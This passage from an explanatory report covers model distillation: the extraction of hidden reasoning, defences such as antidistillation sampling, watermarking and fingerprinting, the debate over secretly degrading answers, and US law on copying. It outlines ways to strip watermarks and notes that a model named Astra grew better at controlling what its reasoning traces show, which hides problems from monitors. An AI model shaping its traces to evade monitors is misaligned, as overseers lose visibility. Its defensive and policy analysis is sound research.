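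The test compares two models as well as two sets of defences, and the updated defences combined the conversation check with new training and classifiers that also look for leaks in the data the model sends to outside tools, so the test can't separate their effects. Attackers' success fell much further for reasoning from earlier requests, the only kind the conversation check protects, so that check probably helped a lot. The figures are averages over the six attackers, and the best of them may have done considerably better.

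Descriptions of Anthropic's October estimate of a 90% to 99% reduction, which is based on its real traffic, differ in scope. Anthropic writes in the introduction to its announcement that the "amount of data harvested by distillers" fell by this much. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower statement that the number of *reasoning tokens* extracted is now 10 to 100 times lower.

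The difference matters because copiers can train on answers too. Suppose a copier used to collect 900 million tokens of reasoning and 100 million tokens of answers. Cutting the reasoning a hundredfold would leave the copier with nine million tokens of reasoning and all 100 million tokens of answers. OpenAI counts an attack as successful only if it extracts hidden reasoning, so its success rates also leave out copying from answers.

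### What copiers can learn from summaries and answers

OpenAI's experiment with student models, mentioned earlier, measured how much the exact traces are worth. The teacher was a model of the same class as Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. These are the students' scores with the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens:

| Benchmark | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
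|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on the exact traces gave a clear advantage, which supports OpenAI's decision to hide them. But after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher than the student trained on exact traces had scored before reinforcement learning. Someone who can't get the traces can therefore make up much of the loss with further training.

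The advantage also depended on how long the students could reason. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning (18.0% versus 13.6%). The other student may have learned to reason at greater length than this smaller budget allowed.

Javaheri and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from hiding traces. They gave a weak model the summaries and final answers and asked it to fill in the missing reasoning. The reconstruction had to be about as useful for training as the hidden trace, but could differ from it. They first tried this with an open teacher whose real traces they could see and a three-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much from the reconstructed traces as from the real ones. They then applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.6,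 GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI trained its student on the summaries without expanding them and used only light reinforcement learning. It also tested for skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, while Javaheri and colleagues mostly used mathematics problems and much smaller models. Hiding traces may protect specialised skills in long tasks better than it protects the general habit of working through a problem.

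Javaheri and colleagues also suggest why reinforcement learning makes up for poor copied data. In their experiments, distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made the correct solutions more likely on the first attempt. The copied data only has to give the student a few useful approaches, and an imperfect trace can do that.

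### Antidistillation sampling

Hiding the reasoning trace also hides it from honest customers. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the trace but choosing its tokens so that a student model trained on it performs worse.

The developer doesn't know what the copier's student looks like, so it uses a small stand-in, called the proxy model. For each token *x* that the teacher might write next, the developer wants to know how training on it would affect the proxy:

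Δ(*x*) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ).

Here θ is the proxy's weights, θ⁺ is its weights after one training step on the token, and ℓ is the proxy's loss on some task, such as a set of maths problems. A higher loss means worse performance, so a positive Δ marks a token that would harm a student.

Running a training step for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead make a slightly damaged copy of the proxy once, by moving its weights a small distance ε in the direction that increases the loss fastest. They then compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each token:

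Δ̂(*x*) = [ln *p*(*x*; damaged proxy) − ln *p*(*x*; proxy)] ÷ ε.

If the damaged proxy considers a token more likely than the original does, training on that token pushes a student towards the damage. The teacher now picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(ln *p*(*x*; teacher) ÷ τ + λΔ̂(*x*)),

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the poison.

Suppose the teacher is explaining a sum and the next word could be "add", "combine" or "eat". With τ = 1, invented values of Δ̂ give these probabilities:

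| Token | Δ̂ | No poison (λ = 0) | Weak poison (λ = 0.5) | Strong poison (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | −1 | 60% | 35.2% | 2.3% |
| combine | 1 | 39% | 62.2% | 82.1% |
| eat | 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Weak poisoning mostly replaces one sensible word with another, but strong poisoning produces nonsense about one time in six, which would quickly ruin a long explanation.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of seven billion weights and a student and proxy of about three billion each, from different model families. At one setting, the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly, but training on its traces made the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature, a simpler method that makes all the teacher's choices more random, had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

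Most of this protection disappeared when Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning. Their three strengths of poison reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% relative to normal. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker strengths performed almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest poison did lasting harm, and no customer would want a teacher that inaccurate. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. But the student in this test had only half a billion weights, so the result may not hold for a leading model.

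### Keeping altered traces readable

Accuracy alone understates the harm to customers, because a teacher model can reach the right answer through a reasoning trace that nobody can follow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes traces from antidistillation sampling with broken grammar, meaningless tokens and endless repetition. Another method, Defensive Output Generation, produced traces that abruptly changed the subject or repeated themselves in different words. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language although the question was in English.

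Such obvious damage also makes the poison easy to remove. A copier can delete traces with repeated phrases or unexpected languages, or have another model rewrite them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* therefore looks for changes that are harder to detect, drawing on research into which sentences in a trace most influence the rest of the reasoning.

A gentler method rewords the trace but keeps its content. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a program that removes the model's remarks to itself, such as "wait, let me check that", and reorders intermediate conclusions. The remarks add little for a reader, but they are hard for a student model to predict, so they have a large effect on its training. When a student with 32 billion weights was trained on the rewritten traces, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.2% to 46.9%. That would slow copying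 but not stop it, and reinforcement learning might recover some of the difference.

### Watermarks that pass into the student

A developer that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it by watermarking its model's text, which means hiding a statistical pattern in the choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary afresh at every step into "green" and "red" tokens. The model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green tokens.

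If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the test calculates

*z* = (*G* − 0.5*T*) ÷ √(0.25*T*).

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens gives *z* = 30 ÷ 7.07 ≈ 4.2. About one in 90,000 ordinary texts would score that high.

A student trained on watermarked answers picks up some of the same preferences. If it chose green tokens 52% of the time, a single brief answer would be too short to show this, but a developer with about 11,000 tokens of its output would again get a *z* of about 4.2. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) detected watermarked training data with high confidence even when it made up only 5% of the fine-tuning text.

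Copiers can remove the watermark, though. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* Paraphrasing the training data to target the watermark's pattern eliminated the watermark. So did a correction applied while the trained student generated text, which cancelled the preferences it had inherited. The correction needed little computing power and preserved what the student had learned from the teacher.

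Even an intact watermark shows only that the student's training data contained the teacher's text, not how the text got there. People publish chatbot answers on websites, and DeepSeek acknowledged that its web data included answers from OpenAI's models. A developer could give each group of suspicious accounts its own watermark key. A match with one of those keys would be much stronger evidence than a match with a watermark used in everybody's answers.

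A fingerprint is a more specific trait, such as an unusual answer to a question almost nobody asks, that the developer plants in the teacher and later looks for in a suspected copy. It works like a harmless backdoor. A copier that never asks the question won't collect the answer, so the developer would have to spread the trait through ordinary answers. The hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues passed on through innocuous text could serve this purpose. They mostly survived paraphrasing, but only when marked examples made up a large share of the student's fine-tuning data.

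### Should countermeasures be secret?

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends subtly altering responses to suspected copiers. Three months earlier, Anthropic had abandoned similar secrecy after the outcry over Claude Fable 5, described in the previous section.

The hidden safeguard limited help with developing leading language models, according to a passage from Anthropic's safety document quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic could change the customer's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations as it wrote, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to the same passage, its measures against distillation were visible, so the hidden limits concerned what customers asked for help with, not whether they were collecting training data. Willison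 reports that under the reversed policy, the API also gives a reason when it refuses a request.

Developers have a reasonable case for hiding their safeguards from copiers. Secrecy makes the safeguards harder to probe and the copied data harder to clean. A program can delete a visible refusal from the training set within milliseconds, but if some answers might contain subtle errors planted by the developer, the copier has to check all of them. The developer can also test later whether a competitor's model repeats those errors.

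But hidden errors are least effective in code and maths, where copiers most want data. As described earlier, copiers test code and compare maths answers with known solutions before training on them, which would remove many of the altered answers. The alterations would survive more often in subjects without an automatic check, such as medical or legal advice, where honest customers are also least able to notice a mistake.

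Honest customers would certainly receive some of the altered responses. In the screening example from the previous section, 9,990 of the 18,990 requests that the classifier flagged were legitimate, and a developer that silently altered every flagged response would give those requests worse answers. Altering responses can harm bystanders even when the developer has correctly identified a copier's account. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed their own customers' requests to Claude, so deliberately faulty code could end up in the software of an engineer who thought they were using Kimi.

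Customers who know that a developer sometimes secretly degrades its outputs also can't tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one. These harms seem too great to justify secretly altering factual answers or code. A watermark is easier to defend because it doesn't have to make an answer false. If developers do degrade answers, they could limit the harm by announcing the practice, publishing how often they use it, and letting customers ask for a review.

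### Customers who need to see the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning trace also makes it harder for companies to monitor the agents they use. O'Shei argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to see what an agent is doing. The trace often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage.

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete temporary files, and the trace contains the sentence "the backup folder looks temporary too". An engineer or monitoring program that read it could step in. If they saw only the summary "identifying files to remove", they would have no warning, and the company would learn of the mistake only after the backups were gone.

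Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers written reasoning a potentially richer signal for monitoring than actions and outputs alone. OpenAI can read its models' full reasoning traces, but customers responsible for an agent's actions have to rely on a summary.

Full traces would not make agents safe. O'Shei acknowledges that traces are not always reliable, and OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its traces, which can hide some problems from monitors. Customers can also limit an agent's permissions and require approval before it deletes anything. These controls work even if the trace is misleading, but they don't show why the agent tried to delete the backups.

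Antidistillation sampling would be an even worse basis for monitoring, because customers would see a trace that the developer had deliberately distorted. A better compromise would be to run the monitoring on the developer's servers. The customer could specify what to look for, such as any plan to touch the backups, and a program with access to the full trace would raise an alarm without revealing the text. The developer would have to limit the number and detail of these checks, since a copier could otherwise use the results to reconstruct the reasoning. Developers could also show full traces to customers whose identity and purpose they had verified, although those traces could still be stolen or resold.

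## What the law requires and allows against copying

Most of the defences against copying described so far are voluntary. No law covered here clearly obliges a developer to stop customers from training a model on the answers they buy. Developers have more legal options for pursuing those who copy their models, but these work better against resellers than against a laboratory abroad.

### Whether developers must prevent copying

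The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 comes closest to addressing model extraction directly. It requires that developers who offer an API "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API", and gives the example of a rate limit, which slows attempts to reverse engineer the model. Because the standard requires mitigation rather than prevention, a developer with sensible rate limits could probably claim conformity even if a proxy network spread its requests over thousands of accounts to get around them.

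It is less clear whether distillation counts as an attack. ETSI defines an "adversarial attack" as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it makes errors or does something unintended. Tricking a model into printing its hidden reasoning fits this definition, but asking it 50,000 ordinary coding questions doesn't, because the model responds as its developer intended. However, the API provision says "attacks" without "adversarial", and its mention of reverse engineering suggests a broader meaning.

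ETSI also recommends ("should") that developers check whether outputs let users reverse engineer "non-public aspects of the model or the training data". This suits parameter extraction better than distillation, because a model's width, last layer and hidden reasoning are non-public, whereas distillation can copy abilities that the developer advertises, such as writing code. ETSI requires ("shall") organisations that run a model to log users' actions to support investigations. This provision doesn't mention distillation, but it is more useful against it.

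Article 55 of the AI Act imposes a cybersecurity duty on developers of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't mention copying through an API. Recital 115, which explains the duty, lists "model theft" among the dangers to consider, along with leaks, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. An intruder could take any of these from the developer's systems, so "model theft" most naturally means taking the model itself rather than copying it through an API. A recital can't create a duty, though courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles.

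Article 55 also requires providers to reduce systemic risks that stem from the use of their models. If copying passed dangerous abilities to a model without safeguards, the Commission could argue that the original provider should have guarded against the copying. The provider could reply that the risk comes from the copier's model, not its own.

The limits on output in the EU Code of Practice are meant to stop weights from leaking through software that can read them. A signatory would probably not have broken the Code's security commitment if someone copying its model had collected millions of answers but no weights. If that person had used stolen API keys, the signatory might have to report a cyberattack.

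California's SB 53 concerns the "transfer" of unreleased weights. Distillation transfers no weights, but recovering a model's last layer from API responses transfers a small share of them, so a court might apply the wording to parameter extraction. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that treated some distilled models as frontier models if the computing used to make them cost more than $5 million, which would have put duties on the developer doing the copying. The state later agreed to rewrite the act along the lines of SB 53.

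Lawmakers can write rules for both kinds of copying. An amendment that Representative Robert Latta proposed in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lists copying weights and "systematic querying" as separate weaknesses of AI systems.

Developers still have a legal reason to protect their outputs. American trade-secret law protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep their information secret, so a developer that leaves its models' reasoning exposed may lose the right to sue whoever collects it.

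### An invented case

Suppose an American company sells access to a model called Lantern 2. The company's terms forbid resale, use from China and training competing models on Lantern 2's outputs. A reseller in Singapore opens 2,000 accounts under false names and sells access to Northlake, a Chinese AI laboratory. Northlake sends the model five million coding tasks, gets it to output its hidden reasoning in 10,000 of them, and trains its own model on the results. The company closes the accounts in March, but the reseller opens new ones in April and Northlake continues to use the model.

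Under American law, the developer's four most obvious claims would look roughly like this:

| Claim | Against the reseller | Against Northlake |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong | Weak, because it never accepted the terms |
| Trade secrets | Possible for the hidden reasoning | Fairly good for the hidden reasoning, weak for the answers |
| Computer misuse | Strong after the March ban | Fairly strong after the ban, if Northlake knew about it |
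| Copyright | Very weak | Very weak |

### Breach of contract

The reseller accepted the terms when it opened the accounts and then broke them. The developer would still have to quantify its loss, which is difficult if the reseller paid the normal price for every token.

Northlake itself did not accept the developer's terms, but the developer could argue that the reseller acted as Northlake's agent, or sue Northlake for inducing the reseller to break its contract. For the second claim, the developer would have to prove that Northlake knew about the terms. An advertisement promising access to models that "don't accept Chinese customers" would be good evidence.

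Copyright law can also defeat a contract claim, because federal law overrides state-law claims that are really complaints about copying. The song-lyrics site Genius planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics and found the pattern in Google's search results. It claimed that Google had broken the site's terms, but in 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of that claim because copyright law overrode it. The developer of Lantern 2 has a better argument, because its terms also restrict who may have an account and where they may use it. A court might enforce those restrictions and still reject the ban on training.

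### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret. Lantern 2's individual answers don't qualify, since the developer sells them to anyone who follows its terms. The model's hidden reasoning is much more likely to qualify, especially if the developer encrypted it and blocked attempts to extract it.

The developer must also prove that Northlake obtained the secret by improper means. The act counts misrepresentation as improper but allows reverse engineering. Northlake would say it had only asked questions and studied the answers. The developer would point to the false names on the accounts, and Northlake would answer that the reseller had chosen them.

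An insurance case offers the developer some help with the ordinary answers. Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices, and anybody could get quotes from its database online. A programmer hired by a competitor used automated requests to collect more than 43 million quotes. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that taking so many could be improper even though each one was public. But Compulife's database existed before the programmer copied it, while Lantern 2 generated its answers only in response to Northlake's questions. A court might therefore not accept that those five million answers were ever the developer's secret.

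### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the act, because it restricts which parts of a computer people may access, not their reasons for accessing them. By the same logic, a customer who opens an account honestly and trains a rival model on the original model's answers probably breaches only their contract with the developer.

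Northlake is in a worse position because it came back after the ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures, a company that had entered Facebook accounts with their users' permission, could no longer rely on that permission alone once Facebook had told it to stop. Northlake could claim that it never heard about the ban, but the sudden loss of 2,000 accounts would have been hard to miss.

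Even a successful claim would bring in little money. The developer must show at least $5,000 of losses within a year, and an investigation would easily cost that much. But *Van Buren* linked these losses to technical harm, such as damage to computers. The developer could therefore recover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, but probably not the sales it lost to Northlake's new model.

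### Copyright

American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so answers that Lantern 2 wrote alone have no copyright. Developers' terms also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. The developer cannot claim copyright in the model's coding skill either, because copyright protects particular expression, not methods or abilities.

A developer has another reason to avoid this claim. Companies that train on books and news articles argue that copyright law permits it as fair use, and a victory over Northlake could weaken that defence. The argument might go as it did in February 2025, when a judge rejected Ross Intelligence's fair-use defence for training a competing legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions. Ross appealed. Those summaries had human authors, unlike Lantern 2's answers.

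### Collecting a judgment abroad

If the developer won in California, it would still have to collect from a company in China. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments, but no treaty requires them to. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce, because China and the United States have both joined an international convention on such awards. But Northlake never agreed to arbitrate, so arbitration would help mainly against the reseller.

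The developer may care more about stopping the copying than about money, but an American court order has limited effect on a model whose weights are already on the internet. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, thinks the computer misuse and trade-secret acts are probably inadequate against industrial-scale copying by state-affiliated actors.

### What H.R. 8283 would do

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, Republicans from Michigan, introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, Huizenga also offered the measure as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment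 to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment would give the Commerce Department most of the work originally assigned to the State Department. The measure had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed American model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. At least one of three further conditions must apply:

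- the copier gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- the copier uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- the copier breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs

Northlake's conduct would meet all three. Officials could infer its purpose from the number and timing of its requests, their focus on coding, the coordinated accounts and the date of its next model. The reseller would count as a "fraudulent account network provider". The bill exempts anyone who does nothing more than help people reach the internet for free expression.

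As introduced, the bill gives the State Department 180 days to identify copiers and resellers. The department would publish the copiers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the president could freeze both groups' American property. A committee of officials would also vote on adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them.

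The required vote may cover very few companies. It applies to those that officials identify *after* the first assessment, and the deadline is 210 days after the bill becomes law. If the assessment took all 180 days, a vote would be required by the deadline only for companies identified in the next 30 days. No vote would be required on the copiers in the first assessment, who are probably the best known. Congress presumably didn't intend this, but the June amendment uses the same wording. The Commerce Department doesn't need the bill to add companies to the Entity List.

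The bill doesn't require developers to prevent copying. Advising the government and reporting attacks would be voluntary, and developers would receive a public guide to good practice. The bill's penalties apply only to foreign people and organisations, so if Northlake were in Texas, the developer would have to rely on its own lawsuit.

### What the executive branch has done

The White House set out its position in NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The memorandum came out the day after the committee approved the bill, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Such a memorandum can guide federal agencies, but it can't create new duties for private companies by itself. In July, a senior administration official made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot had used Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to *White House accuses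 Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

By mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department's new rule in November concerns chips, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). That same month, a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

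Putting a company on the US Entity List may not stop it from copying models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, for reasons other than copying, and Anthropic accused it of copying Claude in the summer of 2026. A company that already can't buy American chips freely has less to lose from another penalty. Sanctions might deter Alibaba more than Zhipu, because Alibaba does far more business abroad.

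*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If the report is accurate, the letter restricts where Anthropic may send those models but doesn't require it to stop customers from training on their answers. Mills also reports that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

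A bipartisan bill from October would add federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance is normally voluntary, but a court might later use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

### Could the bill catch ordinary research?

The Center for Data Innovation supports H.R. 8283 in principle but objects that it relies too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a developer could turn a lawful experiment into an "attack" by adding a sentence to its terms.

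Suppose a doctoral student in Canada pays for an account under her own name and breaks its terms by training a small model on 2,000 answers. She meets the bill's third condition. She also counts as an "entity of concern", because the definition includes any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they live. An American student who did the same would not be covered.

Critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). This would protect the student and still cover Northlake. But it might miss a company that buys other customers' transcripts, since the buyer needs no false account. Congress could separately penalise anyone who knowingly buys transcripts that a reseller obtained by fraud.

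The bill's supporters can reply that it exempts authorised training and that its sanctions are optional. The government is unlikely to freeze a student's bank account because of 2,000 answers. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that backs the bill, is more concerned about companies that use distillation to get around American controls on chip exports. Even so, a university's lawyers might advise against a project that technically meets the definition, and an explicit exemption for small-scale research would barely weaken the bill.

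何 reports that critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the public list, because the list may otherwise depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. As introduced, the bill bars the State Department from publishing developers' confidential information without their permission and sets out no way to appeal. The September advisory listed models released after the ones they had supposedly helped to train, which is a good argument for outside checks. Publishing all the evidence would show copiers how developers detect them, but an independent reviewer could examine it in private.

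### Developers' own use of other people's work

Many people find it hard to sympathise with AI companies that complain about copying, because the companies trained their models on books, articles and websites, mostly without asking. Some authors are suing them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

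Developers can answer that copiers use false identities and break contracts, while developers had no contract with most of the authors whose books they trained on. This difference is real, but many websites have terms that forbid scraping, and their owners could make much the same complaint about developers' crawlers that ignored those terms.

Northlake would gain little from this argument in court. American judges can refuse some remedies to a company with "unclean hands", but the misconduct generally has to concern the same dispute. The developer's treatment of novelists has little to do with Northlake's fake accounts. Letting Northlake win also wouldn't help the novelists, whose work may have contributed to both models.

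The comparison is stronger as a guide to policy. If Congress decides that training on a company's outputs without permission deserves sanctions, authors will reasonably ask why training on their work without permission doesn't. A rule against fraud would be easier to defend than a rule against training, because it would treat using a fake account as wrong regardless of whose text the copier wanted.

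### When rivals share information

Competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and the large AI developers compete for the same customers. Sharing the network addresses of a fraudulent proxy service carries little legal risk. In a 2014 policy statement, the US competition authorities said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to cause problems. The risk grows if companies also exchange customer names, prices or sales volumes, or agree on which customers to refuse.

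Suppose one developer tells three others that a startup seems to be copying models, and all four close its accounts. If the suspicion was wrong, the startup could argue that its largest competitors had organised a boycott. The developers would be safer if they shared only technical indicators and each investigated before making its own decision.

A 2015 federal law protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats, but it may not cover information about distillation. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys would probably qualify as a threat, but training a model on answers from a legitimate account might not. The law's original term ended in September 2025, so its protection depends on Congress renewing it. H.R. 8283 contains no antitrust exemption, but it would let developers report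 attacks confidentially to the Commerce Department, which would avoid some of the antitrust risk of rivals dealing with each other directly.

The terms of service also raise a competition question. If every leading developer forbids customers from using its outputs to build competing models, a new company loses a cheap way to catch up, even if it pays full price and uses its real name. Developers reply that they shouldn't have to help train models that could replace theirs, and that newcomers can distil open models whose licences allow it, such as DeepSeek's R1. That reply is weaker for capabilities that only the best closed models have. A paid licence for distillation would let honest newcomers buy those capabilities, although a developer could set a price that few could afford.
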